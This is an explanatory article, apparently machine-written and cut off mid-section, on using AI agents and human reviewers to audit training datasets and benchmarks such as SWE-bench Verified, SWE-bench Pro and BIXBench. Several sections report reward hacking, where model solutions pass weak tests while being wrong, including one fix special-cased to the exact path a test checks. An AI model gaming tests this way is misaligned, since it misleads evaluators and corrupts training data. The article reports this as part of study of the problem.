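# AI agents as data auditors in machine learning, and how people supervise them

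## What a data audit checks, and how people did it by hand

A data audit is a systematic check of the items in a dataset for errors, ambiguity, duplication, legal problems or unfitness for their purpose. An item may be a web page, a labelled photograph, a ranked pair of answers, or a programming exercise with its tests. Developers audit data because they use it to train and test models. A model learns the wrong thing from a bad training item, and a bad test item leads developers to count correct answers as wrong or wrong answers as correct. For most of the field's history, people audited data by reading items, sometimes after a simple program had picked out the suspicious ones. Auditing agents, which are language models that inspect data with tools and report what they find, now do part of this work under human supervision.

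### Where data enters, and what can be wrong with it

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage in building a family of open language models. A model first trains on about 6 trillion tokens (word fragments) of raw text, mostly from the web and academic papers. It then trains on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts, with an emphasis on mathematics, code and long documents. After that, it learns from example answers to imitate, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement-learning tasks, which it attempts and a program or another model scores. The developers use benchmarks, which are collections of test tasks, to guide their choices throughout and to produce the published scores.

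The amount of data varies greatly between stages. For the earlier OLMo 2, *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) gives 22.4 terabytes of initial training text, 939,000 example answers, 378,000 preference pairs and 29,900 reinforcement-learning prompts. A well-funded team could read all the reinforcement-learning prompts, but nobody could read all the initial text.

Audits of raw text check for crude faults. Human raters for *Quality at a Glance* (2021), an audit of multilingual text from web crawls, used codes for the wrong language, strings that were not language, boilerplate and incorrect translations. According to their instructions, it is often unclear what counts as boilerplate. For *HPLT 3.0* (2025), a large multilingual text collection, native or fluent speakers inspected random documents in 23 languages, 348 per language on average. They found pornography in under 2 percent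 of documents for most languages, and a Bosnian dataset that was mostly Serbian. Inspectors of an earlier release, in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), judged about 10 percent of documents unnatural on average and found that 31 percent of the Asturian documents were in another language. This kind of inspection estimates how bad the text is but cleans almost none of it, because the inspectors read only a small sample.

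Annotators are people paid to label, write, rank or correct data. In the data they annotate, the item itself is often fine but the judgement attached to it is wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) sorts faulty labels by whether another label clearly fits better, two labels both fit, neither of the two fits, or reviewers cannot agree.

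A reinforcement-learning task has more parts that can break: an instruction, a software environment, and a verifier, the program that decides whether an attempt earns a reward. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 read all three parts of the tasks in TMax, an open collection of about 14,400. It labeled each task either clean or with one of seven problems: tests so weak that a wrong solution passes, tests that contradict the instruction, missing files or software, leaked answers, ambiguous instructions, tasks too easy to teach a model anything, and other faults such as test code that crashes. It judged 35.8 percent of the tasks clean and 40.4 percent to have tests that were too weak. One task called for a C program that watches a folder and archives log files by specified methods. Its tests checked only that a process with the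 right name was running, that the output files existed and that the totals were right, so a program in another language could pass.

Those shares rest on one model's judgment. Yao and colleagues gave 120 of the tasks to a different model, without the original verdicts. Its verdicts matched 94 of the 105 "defective" verdicts but only 6 of the 15 "clean" ones, so the clean share may be too high.

Faulty tests let wrong work into training data. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined 873 solutions from a public training set for coding agents. All had passed their tests, but their code differed from the reference solution, which the dataset treats as correct. When Rajan ran each solution beside its reference, 19.4 percent gave a different result on a case that the task description covers. A language model reviewed those differences and judged 6.9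 percent of the 873 solutions to be wrong fixes. The figure for another public training set was 5.4 percent. One wrong fix contained a special case for the exact path that the test checks. No person labelled any of these cases, so the percentages depend on the reviewing model.

It is less clear how much this hurts the trained model. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, points out that random scoring mistakes tend to cancel out over many attempts, whereas a weak test rewards the same wrong program every time it appears. Zhang trained the same small model on the same 250 Python exercises under two sets of tests, the original set (about three per exercise) and a much larger one (about 105 per exercise). After 400 training steps, the model trained with the larger set scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on new exercises. The differences for two other small models also stayed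 within the margin Zhang had fixed in advance. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training, and cites work by Egashira and colleagues in which deliberately planted, systematic errors of this type could make training collapse.

A benchmark task has the same parts plus a reference solution. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, treat an audit as a search for contradictions among the task's four parts: instruction, reference solution, grading script and environment. In one task they examined, the instruction named one data file but the reference solution read a different one. In another, the instruction asked for drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the grading script looked for the drugs' ordinary names. Each part looks reasonable on its own, and both tasks had passed several rounds of human review. A benchmark can also be contaminated,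 meaning that a model was trained on the test tasks or their answers.

### Manual review in full: SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench is a benchmark of real programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and a user's report of a problem, and must change the code to fix the problem. Hidden tests then grade the change. Some fail before the fix and should pass after it, and others check that the rest of the software still works.

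OpenAI wanted to use the benchmark in its risk evaluations, but its staff suspected that some problems were close to impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from the library scikit-learn, where a user had reported that the software ignored a setting. The hidden test required the corrected program to issue a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the developers had chosen in a discussion the model could not read, so a competent fix would almost certainly fail.

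OpenAI recruited 93 developers with experience in Python. Its engineers first carefully labelled 50 problems themselves, and every candidate had to pass an onboarding test based on those. The developers then reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen problems, with three people reviewing each. Each reviewer rated, from 0 to 3, how underspecified the problem description was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. A rating of 2 or 3 meant that the problem should be removed. Reviewers also estimated how long a fix would take and could report any other serious defect.

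OpenAI kept the most severe of the three ratings for each problem, so one objection was enough to remove it. Reviewers objected to the description in 38.3 percent of problems and to the tests in 61.1 percent. These objections and other defects led OpenAI to remove 68.3 percent of the problems, leaving roughly 540. The final 500 included as many of the slow, difficult problems as possible, and OpenAI chose the rest at random.

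The one-objection rule deliberately discards some sound problems to catch more faulty ones. To take invented figures, suppose each of three reviewers independently notices a real fault 60 percent of the time and wrongly objects to a sound problem 10 percent of the time. They would catch 94 percent of the faults but throw out 27 percent of the sound problems. OpenAI acknowledged that its filtering was probably overzealous but judged the loss worthwhile. GPT-4o solved 16 percent of the original benchmark and 33.2 percent of the new one. Some of that gain could have come from a shift towards easier problems, but scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the review had removed impossible ones.

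Even this much labour left faults in the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports material faults in 59.4 percent of 138 hard problems from the verified set.

### An older shortcut: let a program choose what people read

Three years before SWE-bench Verified, Northcutt and colleagues divided the work differently. They wanted to know how many labels were wrong in ten standard datasets of images, text and audio, including ImageNet, whose 50,000 validation photographs researchers commonly use as a test set. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so a program flagged possible errors and people checked those.

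The program used a method called confident learning. A model estimates, for each item, the probability of every possible label, and the procedure ensures that it has not trained on that item's own label. From these estimates the method builds a table *Q*, in which the entry *Q*(*i*, *j*) is the estimated probability that an item carries label *i* while its true label is *j*. The diagonal of the table holds the correctly labelled items, so the estimated share of errors is

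ρ = 1 − Σᵢ *Q*(*i*, *i*).

The program then picks ρ × *n* suspects from a dataset of *n* items, choosing those where the model's score for the best alternative label exceeds its score for the given label by the most.

Five crowd workers reviewed each suspect, or each one in a random sample for the two datasets with the most suspects. They saw the given label and the program's alternative, and chose one, both or neither. If fewer than three of the five supported the given label, it was counted as wrong. On average, the workers confirmed 51 percent of the suspects as errors, and at least 3.3 percent of a dataset's labels were wrong. The error rate ranged from 0.15 percent in the handwritten digits of MNIST to about 10 percent in the sketches of QuickDraw.

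Removing the errors barely changed the ranking of 34 image models on ImageNet. But correcting the labels drastically changed their ranking on the mislabelled images alone, where one model, NASNet, fell from first to 29th.

### Filters, judges and agents

Confident learning is an automated filter, meaning a model or rule that scores or flags each item in one pass without investigating it. Filters are practical to run on very large datasets, but they use no information beyond the pattern they measure, so people had to look at every flagged item before Northcutt and colleagues could call it an error.

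A language model used as a judge can work from written criteria and explain its verdict. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines such a judge as a function that takes an item *x* and a supplied context *C*, such as a rubric or a reference answer, and returns a verdict *J*(*x*, *C*). The judge can use only the item and the context. If the verdict depends on whether a program crashes, and neither includes the result of running it, the judge has to guess.

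An agent can obtain the missing fact. In the survey's formal description, it starts from the item, chooses an action (such as opening a file, running a test or looking up a source), adds the result to what it already has, and repeats this until it stops and gives a verdict. Under this definition, extra calls to a model or a vote among several judges are not enough to make an agent. Some step must obtain evidence, verify a particular point or reconsider a judgement in light of another check, and the result must be used in reaching the verdict. In the scikit-learn problem, a judge that reads the description and the test side by side could notice the warning that the description doesn't mention. An agent could also write a reasonable fix, run the test, see it fail, and repeat the check with a different fix.

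Rajan measured how often a judge is wrong when it doesn't run any code. A language model wrote new tests to block known wrong solutions, and the judge decided whether each test would succeed. Of the judge's favourable verdicts, 61 could be checked by running the tests, and 30 of those were wrong. Rajan concludes that verdicts should be settled by running code wherever possible. Many questions can't be settled this way, such as whether an instruction is fair or a label is sensible. According to You and colleagues, agents' advantage over ordinary judges was uneven on existing comparisons.

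The categories describe what a system does with an item, whatever its makers call it. GPT-5.4 acted as a judge of the TMax tasks because it read them without running them. It also acted as a filter, because tasks were removed from the training set based on its verdicts. For its main check, BenchGuard, the auditing tool of Tu and colleagues, gives a language model all four parts of a task in a single call, which is closer to judging than to investigating.

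### Counting hits and misses

A flag is an auditor's unconfirmed claim that an item is faulty. Adjudication is the final decision, usually by a person, on whether the flag is right and what to do about it. Suppose an auditor checks 100 items, of which 20 are faulty, and flags 16.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Sound | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

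- **Recall** is the share of truly faulty items that the auditor flags: 12 of 20, or 60 percent.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that are truly faulty: 12 of 16, or 75 percent.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of sound items that the auditor wrongly flags: 4 of 80, or 5 percent.

Precision depends heavily on how common faults are. If only 2 of the 100 items were faulty, with the same recall and false-positive rate, about four in five flags would be false alarms. Auditors also tend to lose precision as they gain recall. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), a study of artificial websites for training agents, rule-based checks had high precision but low recall. A language model working in a single pass found more defects but also caused more unnecessary repairs.

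Most audits report how many flags people confirmed. In the example, an adjudicator who reads the 16 flagged items will confirm 12, so precision is 75 percent. Recall also depends on how many of the other 84 items are faulty, which the adjudicator cannot learn from the flagged ones. Recall would be 100 percent if none of the 84 were faulty and 20 percent if 48 were. The false-positive rate is also unknown, because nobody has counted the sound items.

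Northcutt and colleagues had this problem with ImageNet. Crowd workers had confirmed 2,916 errors, about 6 percent of the images. Experts then examined 1,000 images that the program had not flagged, one from each class, and found that 16 percent were mislabelled. If that rate holds for all the unflagged images, about 20 percent of all the images have errors, and the program caught fewer than a third of them. More than half of the errors it missed were images where two labels both fit. If only images with one clearly better label count as errors, the program's recall is roughly 40 to 50 percent, so recall also depends on what the auditors agree to count as an error.

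To measure an auditor's recall, someone must either check items that it passed over or compare its findings with a set of faults found independently. The makers of one benchmark confirmed 12 defects, but Tu and colleagues do not treat these as an independent measure of their tool's recall because the tool had helped to find them. They add that agreement with human experts does not measure precision, because a finding absent from the experts' list may be a real fault that the experts missed.

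To judge auditing agents, we therefore need to know what they find, how often adjudicators confirm their flags, what they miss among the items they pass as sound, and which parts of the work people must still do.

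## Tests of auditing agents against known errors

Tu and colleagues tested BenchGuard, their auditing tool, against two lists of known faults: one that experts had drawn up without the tool, and one that came from BenchGuard's own audit.

### How BenchGuard audits a task

BenchGuard's main check is a single call to a language model, which receives all four parts of a task in one prompt and neither opens files nor runs code. A few rule-based checks run alongside. The model works through six phases in its answer:

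1. Work out from the instruction what output the task requires.
2. Trace the reference solution line by line, checking its data, method and output format.
3. Trace the grading script, checking that it measures what the instruction asks for and accepts every valid form of answer.
4. Look for information missing from the instruction. The model should ignore details that a solver could discover in the supplied files, such as the name of a column, and report choices that nobody could infer, such as a significance threshold.
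5. Check the environment for missing software, wrong file paths and insufficient resources.
6. Merge duplicates and write the report.

In the last phase, the model must combine two flags if one repair would resolve both, and split a flag if someone could repair half of it without the other half. When a fault could belong to either the instruction or the reference solution, the model files it under the instruction. Tu and colleagues reason that people who know their own solution forget which of its choices a stranger couldn't guess. Because of this rule, any count of BenchGuard's flags by type partly reflects its prompt.

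Each flag comes with an explanation, the file and line numbers that support it, a proposed repair and two ratings. Severity is critical (the task is impossible or fundamentally broken), high, medium or low (edge cases). Confidence is the model's own estimate of the probability that the fault is real. BenchGuard drops flags below 0.3 and labels the rest "possible", "likely" (from 0.55) or "confirmed" (from 0.8). The label "confirmed" is unfortunate, because no person has looked at the flag at that point. Tu and colleagues also warn that the ratings are not calibrated, so one can't assume that about 80 percent of the flags rated 0.8 are right. Experts therefore have to decide whether each flag is right, whatever its label.

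BenchGuard also has an agent version, in which a coding agent (Claude Code or Codex) searches a benchmark's own files for the four parts of each task and then applies the same method. The benchmark's makers don't have to convert their files to BenchGuard's format. On ProgramBench, where models rebuild programs from scratch, the Codex version flagged 45 of 200 tasks. The maintainers confirmed some of the flags, but nobody has published a full review of them, so the audit's accuracy is unknown.

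*AgentSuite* describes an automated pipeline that also looks for mismatches between the connected parts of a task. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) uses an agent for the whole audit. The agent is Claude Code running Opus 4.7, with permission to open files, run commands and search. The agent reported 14,024 issues in 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. This total counts the issues it flagged and doesn't measure recall or precision.

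### Two defects in full

The mismatched data file and the SMILES list mentioned earlier both come from ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific data analysis. The instruction names the file `ecg_1000hz.csv`, but the reference solution loads `bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv`. A model that follows the instruction either can't find the file or analyses different data from the reference solution. The grading script then compares the model's output with results the model could not have produced. Tu and colleagues rate the wrong input file as critical.

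The drug task requires one SMILES string per line (ethanol, for instance, is CCO), but the grading script checks whether a given line contains the word "Foscarnet", the name of an antiviral drug. The script therefore fails correct lists and can pass lists in the wrong format. In BenchGuard's procedure, the model finds this fault in phase 3, when it reads the script and already has the required format from phase 1.

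A contradiction can be repaired in more than one way. The drug task could keep its format and get a new grading script, or keep the script and ask for names. Tu and colleagues recommend that a person approve the choice because it changes what the task tests. In *D3-Gym*, Moussa, Li and colleagues (2026) repaired the benchmark and chose to ask for names.

### Twelve defects that the audit itself found

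ScienceAgentBench has 102 tasks from computational biology, geoscience, psychology and materials science. Its creators and nine subject-matter experts had reviewed the tasks in several rounds before BenchGuard audited them. BenchGuard found 12 defects, and the creators confirmed all of them. Besides the two above, the defects include a reference solution with a wrong deforestation rate and another contaminated by test data.

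Tu and colleagues then counted how many of the 12 each of five models found on its own. Claude Opus 4.6 matched 10 exactly, and the other four models matched 7 each. Together they matched 11. Results improved when the prompt also included a program from an agent's attempt to solve the task. Opus then matched 11, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched 10 each, and the five together matched all 12. An attempted solution can reveal, for example, that the grading script rejects a correct answer because its lines are in a different order.

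Since the list came from the audit itself, these figures measure how reliably one model repeats the whole audit's findings, not its recall of all defects. They are also a weak measure of precision, because Tu and colleagues counted only the flags on the 12 faulty tasks and left out false alarms on the other 90. Without the agents' programs, each model raised between 19 and 34 flags on the faulty tasks, of which 41 to 58 percent matched a confirmed defect at least in part. The test does show that the tool can find serious faults in a benchmark that specialists had already checked.

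The repairs changed scores slightly, in both directions. Moussa and colleagues, some of whom had built the original benchmark, rewrote the instructions for nine tasks and corrected the reference solutions or results for three others. With the new instructions, the share of tasks that Claude Code solved with Sonnet 4.6 rose from 44.1 to 45.1 percent. In a simpler setup, where Sonnet 4.6 debugged its own code, the share rose from 35.3 to 38.2 percent. For one small model, Qwen3-8B trained on its own successful solutions, the share of tasks for which at least one of three programs ran properly fell from 43.1 to 41.2 percent. Tu and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that the old version had scored this model too high. But the fall amounts to only two tasks out of 102 and could also be due to chance.

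The repairs are also not independent confirmation of BenchGuard, because Moussa and colleagues started from its flags and thank its first author for helping to construct the corrected version.

### Twenty-four issues that experts found

BIXBench consists of 205 tasks in which a model analyses biological data and answers a short question. Phylo, a company that makes an AI agent for biologists called Biomni Lab, investigated why agents failed so many of the tasks. Its *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026) attributes some failures to ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers. Phylo took a sample of questions, removed some, and revised others with domain experts. The resulting BIXBench Verified-50 has 50 questions, 17 of them revised.

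Tu and colleagues broke the 17 revisions down into 24 issues. In 21 of these, the question left out something the solver needed. For example, one question asked about "benign" genetic variants without specifying whether "likely benign" ones counted. The experts had made their revisions without BenchGuard, so here the share of issues it finds estimates its recall.

| Model | Exact matches (of 24) | Exact or partial matches | Flags on 50 tasks | Cost |
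|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 11 | 23 | 114 | $0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 14 | 43 | $2.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 21 | 102 | $1.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 19 | 66 | $5.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 14 | 58 | $3.64 |
| All five pooled | 20 | 23 | 383 | $14.38 |

The best single model, Opus 4.6, identified 54 percent of the issues exactly, and the five models together identified 83 percent. The whole audit took under 12 minutes. A partial match is a flag that points to the right area without identifying the fault. A model that raises many flags gets partial matches more easily, and Gemini 3.0 Flash raised more than two flags per question. The models missed only one issue entirely, an ambiguous "frequency ratio" in a question about bacterial strains.

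Pooling the models' flags helps only if people keep every flag that any model raises. Of the 24 issues, 15 had exact matches from at least two models and 11 from at least three, so a majority vote of the five would find fewer issues than Opus alone. The models also tended to miss the same issues. Four issues had no exact match from any model, whereas the rates in the table imply only about one if the misses had been independent.

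A single agent did as well as the pool on this benchmark. Codex, using BenchGuard's method, matched 20 issues exactly, and Claude Code matched 14. On ScienceAgentBench, Claude Code did better, finding 10 of the 12 defects to Codex's 7. Codex's ability to look through the files may not be the reason it matched 20 issues, even though GPT-5.4 matched only 12 in a single call. These products differ from a plain model call in more than their tools, and on ScienceAgentBench Codex did no better than GPT-5.4 did without tools.

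More evidence didn't always help. When Tu and colleagues added short summaries of agents' attempts to the BIXBench prompts, Gemini 3.0 Flash's exact matches rose from 11 to 16, while Opus's fell from 13 to 8. They suspect that the summaries were less informative than the full programs they had used on ScienceAgentBench.

### How much weight the 83 percent can bear

The experts' list is independent of the tool's output, but the list and the tool both have ties to Phylo, the company that four of the six people who wrote the BenchGuard paper give as an affiliation. Phylo also had a stake in the revisions. Its product, Biomni Lab, scored 52.2 percent on the full benchmark and 88.7 percent on the verified questions, ahead of its competitors both times. Competing agents also gained a lot, with Claude Code with Opus 4.6 rising from 39.5 to 65.3 percent. Still, people who work at the same company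 may share a view of what makes a question faulty, and a tool built on that view would match their list more closely than one made by outsiders.

Tu and colleagues refined the prompt's list of fault types while auditing ScienceAgentBench and BIXBench, the same two benchmarks they report results on. Recall on an unfamiliar benchmark could therefore be lower.

The list is also incomplete. Phylo removed some of the problematic questions entirely, so the test leaves out their faults. Phylo also deliberately left some details unstated where it thought a competent expert could fill them in. If an agent flags one of these details, the flag matches nothing on the list, even though the reviewers may have seen the same gap and decided to leave it.

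A language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, decided which flags matched which issues, including flags it had raised itself. Its instructions were to choose "partial" when torn between "partial" and "unrelated". Tu and colleagues had two other models repeat the matching. The pool had 20 exact matches with Gemini as judge, 19 with GPT-5.4 and 17 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so recall ranges from 71 to 83 percent depending on the judge. With partial matches included, each judge found 23 or 24. The researchers also checked Gemini's 20 exact matches by hand and found no errors.

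### Sorting the 383 flags

Of the 383 pooled flags, 111 matched an expert issue at least in part. Tu and colleagues sorted the remaining 272 into five groups:

- 112 complained about the grading without showing that it would harm any score.
- 48 disputed scientific choices that were defensible.
- 44 asked for information that the environment already supplied.
- 44 proposed clarifications that were valid but had no effect on scoring.
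- 24 pointed to a contradiction that could change the answer.

The 24 flags indicated only five likely faults, because several models had often reported the same contradiction. One question asks about the jackdaw, but the expected answer seems to describe the zebra finch. In another task, the grading script strips the minus sign from the answer. In a third, the reference solution drops two samples that the instruction never mentions. All five models flagged the dropped samples, but the experts had not. Tu and colleagues suggest that the solution's writer had a scientific reason for dropping them and didn't notice that the question left it out. All five likely faults are in questions that the experts had left unchanged, so the experts' list was probably incomplete, but nobody has yet confirmed the faults.

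These counts allow a rough estimate of precision, which Tu and colleagues don't give. If all the matches and the 24 contradictions are correct, about 35 percent of the flags were useful, or 47 percent counting the valid clarifications. So a benchmark's maintainers would have to dismiss at least half of what the pool reports.

Sorting the unmatched flags took less than an hour, or at most about 13 seconds per flag. Tu and colleagues explain that people can dismiss most flags at a glance because each one cites its evidence. But the people who did the sorting had built the tool and knew the benchmark well, so the timing doesn't show how quickly a newcomer could work, or how many real faults a newcomer working that fast would dismiss.

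### Labels on software changes

Accuracy appears higher in a study of a different task. In *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied how developers modify "skills", packages of instructions for AI agents. They had Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, label 1,220 records of these modifications using a list of 46 kinds of change. Two of the researchers then independently reviewed the labels on 293 randomly chosen records and settled their disagreements by discussion.

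The reviewers removed 30 of the agent's labels and added 136 that it had missed. They kept 95.9 percent of the agent's labels (its precision), and the agent had assigned 83.9 percent of the final labels (its recall). Because the sample was random, these estimates apply to the whole collection, whereas results from BenchGuard's tests can't be generalized in this way.

But the reviewers worked from the agent's labels instead of starting from scratch, so Wu and colleagues call the precision an upper bound. Recall may also be too high, since people who start with a finished list can easily miss what it leaves out. The two reviewers agreed closely (a kappa of 0.83, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but both had seen the same labels, which could have made their answers more alike.

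The reviewers removed 31 of the 38 labels that the agent had marked as low-confidence, so its low ratings were informative. This suggests that such ratings could help direct people's attention, though describing a change is a different task from deciding whether an item is faulty.

### Errors planted on purpose

A list of errors compiled by human reviewers will omit any error that all of them missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors in sound data and recording where they put them. Planting errors can also take less work than having experts produce an answer key. In a separate part of the study by Moussa and colleagues, doctoral students spent 175 hours writing and checking the grading scripts for 50 tasks.

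In *Exploring LLM Agents for Cleaning Tabular Machine Learning Datasets*, Bendinelli, Dox and Holz (2025) took three public tables, on Titanic passengers, meat consumption by country and hotel bookings, and planted errors in the training data by shifting numbers, deleting values and changing categories. An agent could examine the table with Python and submit a cleaned version. A fixed program then trained a model on that version and returned the model's score on clean test data. The agent could try again until it used up its budget.

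None of the four language models tested recovered all the lost performance. They were fairly good at spotting a value that clashed with the rest of its row. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected that landlocked countries such as Nepal had implausibly high fish consumption, but it then multiplied the figures by 0.3, a factor with no basis in the data. The models were much worse at errors that could be found only by comparing rows. In the hotel data, the researchers had added 10 to the lead time of every booking in 2016. Each value looked plausible by itself, and no model detected the shift.

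People found the task hard too. Data scientists given an hour per table improved performance by 6.2 percent on the Titanic data and not at all on the hotel data. Gemini 2.0 Flash raised its gain on the Titanic data from 3.69 to 8.88 percent when given ten times the usual budget. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, so their failures are poor evidence about current models.

The agents could also see after each attempt whether their changes had improved the score on clean data, feedback that an auditor normally lacks. Bendinelli and colleagues counted only the best attempt, which may overstate the gains. They measured the performance of a trained model, so there is no direct count of the errors found or the correct values damaged.

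All the planted errors were in the input columns, so the experiment did not measure how well agents detect wrong labels. To measure this, researchers would have to change a known set of labels in an ordinary annotated dataset, then count how many of the changes an agent flags and how many unchanged labels it disputes. People would need to examine the disputed labels, because real datasets contain mistakes that nobody planted. The planted mistakes would also have to resemble those that annotators make, because an agent that notices a photograph of a cat labelled "truck" may still miss one labelled with the wrong breed.

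## Coding benchmarks reviewed by both agents and engineers

Another way to judge auditing agents is to have engineers review the same items separately and compare the verdicts. OpenAI did this in July 2026 with SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from real software projects. The engineers called more tasks broken than the agent-based review did, though a person made the final decision in both reviews.

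### How OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) presents its benchmark as a much harder successor to SWE-bench. The public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects. As in SWE-bench, hidden tests grade the model's changes to a project's code, but the instructions also include a list of requirements. In eight months, the share of tasks solved by the best models rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how OpenAI, which had recommended the benchmark to other developers, then audited it to find out whether the remaining failures were the models' fault.

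An automated filter checked each task's instructions, its tests, and models' attempts at it, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews.

For the agent path, OpenAI used investigators built on Codex, its coding agent. They had the project's code and a working software environment, so they could run tests, open files and look at how earlier attempts had failed. They needed the code because an instruction that seems vague alone may be clear to someone who can see how the rest of the project handles the same thing. OpenAI had them investigate each task several times. A researcher then read the summaries, made the final judgment and labelled the faults.

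For the human path, five experienced engineers reviewed each task after they were trained on the benchmark's goals, fault types and borderline cases. They formed their own view from the instruction, tests and reference solution before they read the pipeline's analysis, which lowers the risk that they just adopted it. They then chose labels and a severity rating, and escalated disagreements and uncertain cases for further review.

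OpenAI sorted most of the faults into four types:

- Overly strict tests insist on details of the program that the instruction never mentions. In a task from the older SWE-bench Verified, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`. A correct solution that gives the function another name fails before any of its behaviour has been tested.
- Underspecified prompts leave out something that the tests require and that a solver could not reasonably infer. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, describe a task about listing the applications on a Mac. If an application's name was unreadable, the instruction said to use the folder name, which was `Sample.app`. The test expected `Sample`.
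- Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass. Dan and colleagues give the example of a task that adds a cache, whose tests cover only what happens when something goes wrong. A cache that never stores anything passes them.
- A misleading prompt points the solver towards the wrong behaviour. In a task from the Open Library project, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instruction called for one space and the hidden test expected two.

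### Two verdicts on the same 286 tasks

The agent path ended with 200 tasks judged broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. The engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI summarised the two figures as about 30 percent and stopped recommending the benchmark.

Because both reviews covered the same 286 tasks, the totals limit how much the two sets of verdicts can have differed:

| | Engineers: broken | Engineers: not broken | Total |
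|---|---|---|---|
| Agent path: broken | 163 to 200 | 0 to 37 | 200 |
| Agent path: not broken | 49 to 86 | 0 to 37 | 86 |
| Total | 249 | 37 | 286 |

The agent path caught between 65 and 80 percent of the broken tasks in this set, and at least 82 percent of its "broken" verdicts were correct, assuming the engineers were always right. But the engineers may have been wrong about some tasks, because they formed their first view from the instruction, the tests and the reference solution, whereas the agents could also check whether the project's code settled an apparent ambiguity. In addition, a filter had already flagged every task the engineers saw, and no sound tasks were added for comparison, so it is unclear how often the engineers would have found fault with a sound task.

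OpenAI also reports that in 74 percent of cases, the engineers' judgments overlapped with the fault categories the agent path assigned. The Decoder describes this overlap as agreement, which is easy to misread as agreement on whether a task is broken. Based on the totals, agreement on whether a task is broken could be anywhere from 57 to 83 percent. Overlap on categories is also more likely when one side picks more of them, and the engineers more often gave a task several labels.

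The engineers and the agent path differed most on low-coverage tests. Engineers chose these as the most common issue for 9.4 percent of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), compared with 4.1 percent (about 30 tasks) on the agent path. A test that is too weak raises scores, and no failed attempt draws attention to it. OpenAI concludes that its agent path labels tasks conservatively, because it found the same broad kinds of fault as the engineers but undercounted tasks with several of them.

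The 200, however, is the count after the researcher reviewed the agents' findings. The researcher may have rejected some of them, and was unlikely to confirm a fault that no summary mentioned. Measuring the agents' accuracy would require their verdicts from before this review. The current comparison is between one person with reports from several agents and five people who studied the task themselves.

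OpenAI reports that "not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any flagged task, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 249. If "flagged" refers to all 286 tasks, then 37 received some fault label more often than "not broken" and still didn't count as broken. Perhaps the fault had to reach a certain severity, or a certain number of engineers had to agree. But OpenAI also uses "flagged" for the 200 tasks that the agent path judged broken. If that is the meaning here, the engineers may have agreed with all 200 and added 49 of their own. This would put the agent path at the top of the range in the table, with no false alarms and a recall of 80 percent within the set. It is unclear from the published account which reading is right.

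A bigger gap is that the 445 tasks the filter passed got no deep review on either path. If 5 percent of them are broken, the filter caught about 92 percent of the tasks the engineers would call broken. If 30 percent are, it caught only about 65 percent. A random sample of the 445, mixed unmarked with the flagged tasks, would have given an estimate of the filter's recall and the engineers' false-positive rate.

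### Engineers without agents: the hard part of SWE-bench Verified

Engineers did the reviewing in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, published in February 2026. OpenAI ran its model o3 on the problems 64 times and selected the 138 that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each of these problems independently, and another team rechecked every issue they raised. OpenAI says that finding these issues took several large labelling campaigns.

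The tests were too strict in 35.5 percent of the 138 problems. In another 18.8 percent, they checked behaviour that the description didn't mention. One such problem, from the mathematics library SymPy, came from a code change that fixed three bugs. The description covers only one of them but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed the tests. A further 5.1 percent of problems had other faults, which brings the total to 59.4 percent.

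The 59.4 percent is a share of the hard problems only, so it isn't directly comparable to the 30 percent for SWE-bench Pro. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16 percent of all 500 if the 362 outside the hard set are sound. They probably aren't all sound, because a model can pass a broken task. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from Django, the web framework the problem came from. An audit that starts from the problems models fail will tend to miss a problem like this once models have learned its answer.

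*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) checked all 500 problems for one type of fault, tests that would reject a reasonable correct fix. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each problem's description and tests to look for this fault. They ran no code and didn't see the project, so they were judges rather than agents. The paper flagged a problem only if both models rated it 3 or 4 on a four-point scale, meaning that some reasonable fix would fail.

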